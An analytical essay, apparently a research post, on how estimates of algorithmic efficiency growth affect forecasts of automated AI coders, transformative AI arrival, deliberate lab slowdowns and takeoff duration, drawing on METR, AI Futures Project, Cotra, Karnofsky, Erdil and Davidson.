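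A constant return also implies that, among models trained with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for every family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share a recipe but differ in size. The team measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's software tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from ordinary benchmark scores.

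One shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because every size of Llama 3.1 was trained on the same amount of text. Adjusting for that raised the figure to 95%. The paper calls the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families and still shows some flattening.

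The slope, about 0.45, also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. At that slope, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. A horizon that doubles every 7 months grows 3.3x a year, which would take about 14x more effective compute each year. If physical compute supplies about 4x of that, algorithms supply the remaining 3.5x, which matches the study's estimate.

An estimate of 3.5x a year means efficiency doubles every 6.6 months, close to the central case. This estimate includes post-training, unlike the 8.4-month estimate from pre-training. Its 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x a year, or doubling times of about 12 to 2 months. The forecast that follows doesn't use this estimate, so the wide interval doesn't affect it.

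The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon 7 years later than on the old trend, because the 80% horizon is shorter today and more of its remaining growth comes after the slowdown begins.

If the return to compute declines, as the flattening suggests it might, the delays get longer, from 2 years to 7 for a one-week horizon.

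The size of these delays depends on a 7-month doubling time for the horizon, which now looks slow. With a 4-month doubling time, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month in about 14 months, well before 2028. The proportional rule could still be right, but it would then affect only milestones beyond a working month.

Some critics doubt that a compute slowdown would bend the trend so predictably. In the comments on the AI Futures Model, one forecaster predicted that the trend would stay straight in calendar time unless investment stopped or AI sped up research enormously. He pointed to Moore's law before 2010, which fitted calendar time slightly better than cumulative investment in chips. Another commenter cited a study of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did, although production had usually grown so steadily that the two were hard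 to tell apart. Training compute has also grown steadily, so the historical data on AI can't settle the question either.

### What the automated coder's date depends on

Because the efficiency rate largely drops out of the calculation, the date depends on how many horizon doublings remain, how long each takes, and whether each takes less effective compute than the one before. The developers expect that each will, so the trend would curve upward. They reason that AI will eventually beat humans at software tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at a finite date, which it would never do under steady exponential growth.

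A single number, the doubling difficulty growth factor, represents this in the model. If the current doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, N doublings take

T × (1 − d^N) / (1 − d) months

When d is 1, the total is T × N. The table starts from a one-hour horizon and a 5-month doubling time. The forecasters' estimates of the horizon an automated coder needs have differed by roughly as much as the table's two columns do. Kokotajlo now uses one year at 80% reliability, while Lifland's December estimate was about 125 years.

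| Each doubling takes | Horizon of 1 working year (11 doublings) | Horizon of 128 working years (18 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 5% less time | 3.6 years | 5.0 years |
| The same time | 4.6 years | 7.5 years |
| 5% more time | 5.9 years | 11.7 years |

A small change in d moves the longer forecast by years. Making the requirement 128 times as high adds only about eight months to the forecast if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, but nearly three years if every doubling takes the same time.

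The published model behaves the same way. In METR's February 2026 research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa reports that this one parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That range is several times wider than the differences the efficiency doubling time produced in the central rows of the earlier compute-based examples.

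Kokotajlo also ran the model with a pure exponential trend and his other settings unchanged. The automated coder then arrived in 2034, five years later than with the upward-curving trend he preferred. With the horizon doubling every 4 months, as it appeared to have done since developers began scaling up reinforcement learning, even the exponential version gave 2030. He was unsure whether he should have kept the other settings, because an exponential trend changes what a long horizon means and so how long a horizon the automated coder would need.

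One commenter disputed that the argument for an upward curve should affect the date. The argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite concerns how METR's measurement responds to effective compute. It shows that an automated coder needs less effective compute only if the horizon and coding ability rise together. A developer replied that a very long horizon would itself be strong evidence of an automated coder. That seems right for horizons METR has measured, but the evidence is weaker for horizons of many years, which nobody has a test for. Kwa similarly complained that the meaning of a three-year horizon is unclear, since longer projects also involve more feedback from managers.

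The measured trend may also overstate performance at real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear-cut answers, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. An error in h doesn't cancel, because h appears alone in the formula. If the horizon that matters for coding work takes twice as long to double as METR's, the wait is also twice as long.

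### How far the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's revisions show how much these choices matter. With Lifland's median settings, its December 2025 model moved a milestone similar to the automated coder from January 2027 in the team's earlier model to December 2031. About two of those five years came from expecting less help from AI before full automation, partly because the earlier model had implicitly assumed that exponential gains in software efficiency never get harder to achieve. Updated parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each added about a year.

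The forecasts then moved the other way.

| Median date for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | not given |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | not given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR had updated its tests and published results for newer models, and the forecasters shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate. None of these reasons is a new estimate of algorithmic efficiency, which fits the cancellation argument.

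In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because they thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses". One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1x means no help.

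Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2x today, that its excess over one doubles every 5 months, and that it will be 20x at the automated coder milestone. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so this simple calculation gives May 2028. Using his lower bound for today's uplift, 1.04x from a METR study, would give spring 2030. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would give November 2027. The calculation doesn't use the efficiency doubling time.

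The three ways of setting the requirement produced similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the settings for all three and used the same compute projections. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Their uncertainty also remained wide, with 10th and 90th percentiles of June 2027 and October 2070 for Lifland, and January 2027 and April 2030 for Kokotajlo.

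Another check used the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which had predicted AI development in detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. But this method also assumes a steady pace, and they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

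The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3x to 3x unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive at the time, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

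All of the update's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This milestone comes after the automated coder and means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than work without it. In August, Kokotajlo put the median around the end of 2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speed-up, the median fell to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

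The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

A constant doubling time leaves out this kind of speed-up. If efficiency had been doubling every 6 months, physical compute still grows 4x a year, and the 1.7x multiplies the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude, efficiency would have to double every 2.5 months to supply the extra growth. The past rate still cancels out of the requirement, but the forecast now depends on whether the faster pace continues. The August model had predicted little acceleration so soon, and its developers have not settled on why it was wrong.

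### A simpler model with eight parameters

Kwa built his own model for METR because he found the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon. His version drops the horizon and predicts the fraction f of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. It has two equations. The first describes how software efficiency S improves:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

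Here S′ is the yearly increase in efficiency, L is human research labour and C is compute. Human researchers work only on tasks AI can't do, so each remaining task gets twice as much labour when half the tasks are automated, and 100 times as much when 99% are. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

The second equation links automation to effective compute, C × S:

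f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped function that approaches 1 without reaching it. The parameter v sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
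| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further gains, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa describes the values as educated guesses. He also made the deliberately cautious assumptions that AI never automates every task, that automated tasks can't substitute for the ones that remain, and that there is no upward-curving trend in ability. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

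In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date depended most on β and 1/v. Setting β to 0.9 delayed the median only to 2034. The median moved into 2036 only when 1/v, the slowness of automation, exceeded 3.6, a value at which efficiency must rise 37-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or somebody deliberately slows it. By a wall he means something like slower growth in compute and staff around 2030, no new architectures, and laboratories finding nothing else worth spending resources on.

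The sensitivity analysis doesn't vary the rate of 5x a year, which is given as a single value with no range. That rate corresponds to a doubling every 5.2 months, slightly faster than the central case. METR names measuring algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. An error in the rate doesn't cancel, because Kwa guessed v directly in terms of effective compute instead of fitting it to a trend over time. Fitting v to repeated uplift studies or to counts of tasks automated each year, two methods he suggests researchers could use, would restore the cancellation.

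The omission matters less than it appears to if β is right. The next table comes from solving Kwa's equations from January 2026 with every other ranged parameter at its midpoint. With his efficiency growth of 5x a year, 99% automation arrives around the start of 2033, a little after his median. The last column also changes β so that efficiency would keep growing at its starting rate as long as compute and human labour grew at their pre-2029 pace and AI gave no further help.

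| Efficiency doubling time in January 2026 | 99% automation with β at 0.65 | β needed to sustain the rate | 99% automation with that β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2034 | 1.74 | 2039 |
| 6 months | 2033 | 0.58 | 2032 |
| 3 months | 2032 | 0.29 | 2029 |

With β fixed, a sixfold difference in the doubling time moves the forecast date by only about two years. Compute and labour grow so fast that they soon determine the rate of efficiency gains, regardless of the rate in 2026. In the slow case, efficiency growth rises from 1.6x a year to about 3x within three years, and in the fast case it falls from 16x to under 5x.

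But a forecaster who thinks efficiency has doubled every 18 months while inputs grew this quickly should also conclude that further gains are hard to find. That implies a β well above Kwa's range of 0.3 to 1, a range that corresponds to long-run efficiency growth of 2.2x to 15x a year before AI's help. With the higher β, the date moves to 2039, even though efficiency keeps improving at a rate inside the credible range. The claim about 2036 therefore holds in the central and fast cases and depends on β in the slow case.

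One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that Kwa's model seemed "implausibly confident" in 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's forecast, and said he would probably need several more simple models for cases where AI takes longer.

Kwa and the developer disagreed more about whether uplift could narrow the range. Kwa argued that the 2049 date was already doubtful. He calculated that if AI was automating about 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier, automation was spreading fast enough to bring the date before about 2045, even without an upward curve in the horizon. The developer replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift or the shape of the automation curve to be very precise. Kwa agreed that they needed better data but still thought that guesses about uplift should count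 against the longest timelines.

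## Whether transformative AI within decades remains likely at every doubling time

In the slow case, Kwa's claim that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 depends on how hard further gains are to find. A weaker claim, that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few decades, has a better chance of holding at every efficiency doubling time, because over a longer period developers can close a large compute gap even if efficiency improves slowly. But this claim assumes that closing the gap is enough to produce transformative AI, and most people who expect later dates dispute that assumption more than the doubling time.

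### The chance of closing the gap

The earlier illustration assumed that the compute gap is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 12 OOM. The low end is near the 2.8 OOM that separated a 16-hour time horizon from a working year in the central case of the earlier example. The high end is near Cotra's evolution anchor, the most demanding of her six. That anchor requires 10^41 FLOP, 14.3 OOM more than the largest known training run, but in the central case efficiency gains since 2020 would have covered 3.6 OOM of that, leaving 10.7.

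If physical compute also grows 4x a year for four years and 1.25x a year after that, it adds 3.0 OOM in 10 years and 4.0 in 20. The chance of closing the gap is the total growth in effective compute, in OOM, minus 2 and then divided by 10, up to a maximum of 100%. In the slow case, efficiency adds 2.0 OOM in 10 years, so effective compute grows by 5.0 OOM and the chance is 30%.

| Efficiency gains | Growth in 10 years | Chance within 10 years | Growth in 20 years | Chance within 20 years |
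|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stress case) | 3.0 OOM | 10% | 4.0 OOM | 20% |
| Slow case | 5.0 OOM | 30% | 8.0 OOM | 60% |
| Central case | 9.0 OOM | 70% | 16.0 OOM | 100% |
| Fast case | 15.0 OOM | 100% | 28.0 OOM | 100% |
| Central or fast case, with gains capped at 6 OOM | 9.0 OOM | 70% | 10.0 OOM | 80% |

The chance of closing the gap within 10 years is more than three times as high in the fast case as in the slow case. Within 20 years, the chance is better than even in all three cases, so the weaker claim that transformative AI is likely within decades holds across the whole credible range of doubling times. It does not hold if efficiency stops improving altogether.

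With a 6 OOM ceiling on total gains, the slow case stays at 60% after 20 years, but the other two fall to 80%. With GATE's default ceiling of 4 OOM, all three doubling times give about 60%.

### When effective compute is not enough

These figures give only the chance that developers can afford enough effective compute, which might still not produce transformative AI. Karnofsky, who defends Cotra's method, points out that developers must also hire researchers, run experiments and give a system a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter. They may struggle to find training data or environments for some crucial tasks, and some tasks may not be learnable by trial and error at any scale.

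Let q be the probability that enough effective compute produces transformative AI within 20 years. The chance that transformative AI arrives in that time is q times the chance that effective compute reaches the required level within those 20 years.

| q | Slow case | Central and fast cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54% | 90% |
| 67% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 25% | 15% | 25% |

The chance that transformative AI arrives within 10 years is 3.3 times as high in the fast case as in the slow one. The ratio falls to 1.7 over 20 years and 1.1 over 30. Raising q from 25% to 90% multiplies the chance by 3.6 over any period. From about the second decade on, a forecaster therefore learns more by asking what else might block transformative AI than by refining the estimate of the doubling time.

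In the slow case, transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years only if q is above 83%. At a q of 50%, the chance is 30%, which is too low to call arrival likely but substantial enough to justify preparing for it.

Using a single value of q is a simplification, because people will work on the other obstacles while compute grows. Karnofsky expects strong incentives to remove whatever becomes the bottleneck once compute is plentiful, and several decades in which to do it. If so, q is higher over 20 years than over 10. A breakthrough in algorithm design could also produce transformative AI with far less compute than the model requires, which would make these figures too low.

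### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky argues that Cotra's model can help bound the date of transformative AI but not pinpoint it, and he uses it to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. He thinks the model is almost certainly wrong to assume that developers will build such a system in one enormous training run on the hardest tasks. He expects useful narrow systems to attract money and data and gradually take on broader work.

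| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could be sympathetic to |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

He reasons that by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost any training run that anyone has thought necessary, and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics he would express that as a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks claims this large carry a burden of proof.

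Nobody can score these probabilities yet, but we can check the reasoning behind them against newer evidence on efficiency. The lower limits remain well supported. Even in the slow case, the illustrative model closes a gap of 12 orders of magnitude by about 2060. With no further efficiency gains, the chance of closing it by then is still about one in three.

Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% for 2036 holds up less well. He rejected higher probabilities partly because it was hard to imagine enough compute by then if the task requires long-horizon training. Cotra's long-horizon anchor needs 10^38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, 11.3 OOM above the largest known run. If efficiency has doubled every 18 months since 2020, 10.1 OOM remain, and the slow case adds only 5.0 by late 2036. If it has doubled every 6 months, 7.7 OOM remain, and the central case adds enough, at 9.0. Karnofsky described the model's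 efficiency estimates as very simple and didn't expect better ones to change the qualitative picture radically. He was right about 2060 but probably wrong about 2036, because the 2036 limit depended on Cotra's slow efficiency growth.

### Erdil's case for later dates

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance of it happening within 10. Erdil had shortened his forecast since *AI Timelines*, an earlier dialogue in which his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. He expects large economic effects later still, with a median of 2055–2060 for US economic growth above 5% a year (*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*).

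Erdil extrapolates revenue instead of compute. He estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work that people could do remotely, and treats that as the revenue AI would earn by doing all of that work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing as it has, it would reach this level in 7 to 8 years. But he expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling of revenue.

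The timeline depends heavily on how fast revenue is assumed to grow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, which is 7.6 doublings short of $20 trillion. If that revenue doubles every year, it would reach $20 trillion in 2034. With growth slowing as Erdil expects, getting there would take about 33 years if the next doubling takes a year, or 17 years if it takes six months. None of these figures uses the efficiency doubling time.

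Erdil disagrees with other forecasters about efficiency, though. Like Gundlach and colleagues, he thinks that the most important innovations help only at large scale, so he sees no reason to expect efficiency to keep improving at current rates once compute stops growing rapidly. If efficiency growth in the illustrative model slows in proportion to hardware growth after the fourth year, the 20-year chances of closing the gap fall from 60%, 100% and 100% to 33%, 59% and 99%. The spread between the slow and fast cases widens considerably, so the doubling time matters more if Erdil is right about efficiency.

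He also doubts that AI will be cheap to run. He expects it to need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces, and calculates that $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips supplied less than a thousandth of the brains' total. If better algorithms reduced the computation needed to run AI as quickly as the computation needed to train it, efficiency alone would close that gap in 17 years in the slow case, 5.6 in the central case and 2.8 in the fast case. Erdil would reply that each newly automated task has so far needed more computation than the last, as reasoning models and agents did. This dispute is about how much computation harder tasks need, whereas the published doubling times measure how quickly the computation needed for a fixed capability falls.

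### Multiplying many steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a far lower estimate than Erdil's. The paper breaks the arrival of AGI into a chain of events, estimates the chance of each given those before it, and multiplies these chances to get 0.4%. One event is that the cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour. Another is a massive expansion of chip and power production, which gets 46%.

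A commenter objected that these events are strongly correlated. The authors agreed, but replied that each estimate already assumes the earlier events have happened. Otherwise, they would have put the expansion of chip production far below 46%. They also acknowledged the risk of the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster splits an event into so many uncertain steps that the product of their probabilities is tiny whatever the event is. Ten steps at 58% each come to about 0.4%, although no single step looks unlikely.

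The efficiency doubling time mainly affects the cost step. If running an AGI cost $25,000 an hour today and algorithms alone had to cut that a thousandfold, reaching the target would take 15 years in the slow case, 5 in the central case and 2.5 in the fast case. All three dates fall before 2043. If cheap AGI were certain, the final estimate would rise only by the factor that this step removes, so the paper differs from other forecasts mostly in the other steps.

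### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

Slow efficiency gains alone can't explain figures this low. In the illustrative model, the chance of closing the gap by 2050 is 72% in the slow case. Using the panel's 80% as q gives 57%, still well above 40%. Lowering it to 40% by changing only the doubling time would require a doubling time of about 33 months, nearly twice that of the slow case. The panelists more likely expect AI to take a long time to meet the last parts of their demanding definition.

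Their answers to a different question support this reading. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. Experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, which start with technologies as important as agriculture, and superforecasters gave about 32%. The experts therefore think an impact that large by 2040 is more likely than AGI as the panel defines it.

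The panel also expected short-term progress to be slower than it was. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, up from a time horizon of 1.5 hours. That implies a doubling about every 20 months, while other forecasters estimated that recent doublings took about four months. Before the survey closed, METR measured one model's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, close to the panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026.

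Todd found the same pattern when he scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts were mostly too slow, partly because he expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow towards the older trend. The forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This supports late dates for transformative AI if the definition requires economic effects, but it is weak evidence about when the capability will exist.

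The combined forecast of users on the website Metaculus has moved much further than the panel's. In early 2026 it gave AGI a 50% chance by 2033, while in 2020 its median was about 50 years away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Correcting the efficiency rate in the earlier check on Cotra's forecast moved the date by about nine years, so new efficiency estimates probably explain only part of that shift. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates and none seemed especially reliable. Their agreement on direction is weak evidence about the date, since all of them were reacting to the same new models.

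### Objections to language models as a route

Some critics deny that compute is the right thing to measure. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because text alone teaches them too little about the physical world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that they generalise unreliably beyond their training data. The forum essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that AI models can't learn from video in anything like the way they learn from text, despite years of research and ample compute and data, and concludes that scaling won't solve this problem.

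In the illustrative model, this is a claim that q is low. Halving the efficiency doubling time would not rebut it, because developers would only be training the wrong kind of system more efficiently. The author accepts that researchers will solve the problem eventually, so the argument is about how long that takes and is much weaker over 40 years than over 10.

Progress in mathematics has weakened the broader version of the argument. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026 AI appeared to solve one, though formal checking could take years. Marcus had dismissed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction of such progress as "pure fantasy". But mathematics is an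 unusually favourable test, because a computer or another mathematician can check the answer. The results also don't show that models can learn from video. Automating laboratory science probably requires a system that sees as well as a person, though automating most knowledge work may not.

### Deliberate slowing

All of these forecasts would change if developers or governments chose to slow down, and in 2026 several developers said the industry should. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, though he expected progress to still seem fast. Within nine hours, the four largest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed obstacles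 to coordination, including domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

Anthropic then acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continues, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026, in Japanese). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the next generation, and Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

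The six-week delay is small compared with the factors speeding up AI progress. At 4x a year, six weeks of growth in physical compute is 0.07 OOM, which lowers the illustrative chance of closing the gap by less than one percentage point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If the delay had stopped all work for six weeks at that pace, Anthropic would have lost 12 weeks of progress at the old pace, compared with the extra year it had gained over the previous 12 months.

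METR's estimate has weaknesses of its own. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9x as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement and that the earlier pace might have been unusually low.

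A mandatory wait could have more effect than the one-off delay. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic could not have used the July model for capabilities research until October, when the next two were finished or nearly finished. AI would still help with research, but the models used would be a few months out of date.

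Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this slows Anthropic down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are ready. It adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and that new models kept reaching customers.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement because the US lead over China is far shorter. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, according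 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such limits would take effect only above human level, so they would do little to delay transformative AI.

The effect of a long pause depends on what it stops. The next table uses the illustrative model and assumes a five-year halt that starts immediately, after which growth resumes where it left off. One version stops all progress, while the other stops only the growth of training runs and lets researchers keep improving algorithms.

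| Policy | Within 10 years (slow, central, fast) | Within 20 years (slow, central, fast) |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 30%, 70%, 100% | 60%, 100%, 100% |
| Halt to larger training runs only | 25%, 65%, 100% | 55%, 100%, 100% |
| Halt to all progress | 15%, 35%, 65% | 45%, 100%, 100% |

A five-year halt to all progress roughly halves the 10-year chance in the slow and central cases, but lowers the 20-year chance only in the slow case. Halting only the growth of training runs changes the chances very little, because efficiency gains account for most of the progress after the first few years. If Erdil is right that efficiency gains depend on growing compute, a halt to larger runs would also slow research, and its effect would fall between the last two rows.

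## How takeoff duration responds to the doubling time

Takeoff duration is the time AI would take to go from doing part of human work to doing all of it. The arrival date of transformative AI does not determine this duration, though both depend on growth in effective compute. The duration is more sensitive than the arrival date to the efficiency doubling time, because AI may do much of the research during takeoff.

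### Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff as the period between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. A task counts once a firm could profitably automate it with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Davidson estimates that the later AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the earlier one (4 OOM). The arrival formula gives the time this increase would take if AI did none of the research.

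| Physical compute growth | Slow case | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.25x a year | 13.4 years | 5.7 years | 3.1 years |

Davidson's median is about 3 years. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, he gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts under a year and an 80% chance that it lasts under ten. His median is close to the central case's 3.3 years only by coincidence. By Crox's account, effective compute in Davidson's model initially grows only 2.5x a year. At that rate, 4 orders of magnitude would take ten years. Davidson gets a much shorter takeoff because he expects investment to surge once AI is visibly valuable and AI to speed up the research. In his simulations, the help from AI alone shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The same reduction in the central case would give a takeoff of about 16 months.

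The size of the gap is at least as uncertain as the doubling time. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson calculates that a model three times as large would need about ten times as much training compute. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human tasks, the gap might be only 1 OOM, and takeoff without AI's help would last 15 months in the slow case and 7 months in the fast case. But AI is far better suited to some tasks than others, so it might do 20% of the economy's cognitive work long before it could do the rest. Language models appear likely to master some benchmarks with about 4 OOM less training compute than others, and Davidson expects real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do.

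### When AI does part of the research

AI researchers can improve algorithms much sooner than they can build chip factories. If AI speeds up only efficiency gains, those gains make up a larger share of the growth in effective compute, so takeoff duration depends more on the efficiency doubling time. The next table uses the 4 OOM gap, with physical compute growing 4x a year and a constant speedup from AI throughout takeoff.

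| AI multiplies the pace of efficiency gains by | Slow case | Central case | Fast case | Slow case divided by fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 5.0 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 1.7 years | 11 months | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.8 years | 9 months | 5 months | 4.6 |

To finish takeoff within a year, AI would have to speed up efficiency gains 17-fold in the slow case, 5.6-fold in the central case and 2.8-fold in the fast case. Davidson guesses that AI will speed up AI research about 1.3-fold at the start of takeoff if it has automated 20% of research tasks by then, and about 1.8-fold if it has automated 40%. Forethought's median estimate for full automation is an 8-fold speed-up, which would be enough for a one-year takeoff in the central and fast cases but not in the slow case.

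Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on the returns to research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* represents these with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. When r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the last, because the better AI adds research effort faster than further gains get harder to find. When r is 1, software improves at a steady rate, and below 1 each doubling takes longer. With Forethought's other median settings, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last if r is 0.4, 3% less time if it is 1.2 and 14% less if it is 3.6. The value of r falls as software approaches its limits, so at the median, progress speeds up at first and slows after a few orders of magnitude.

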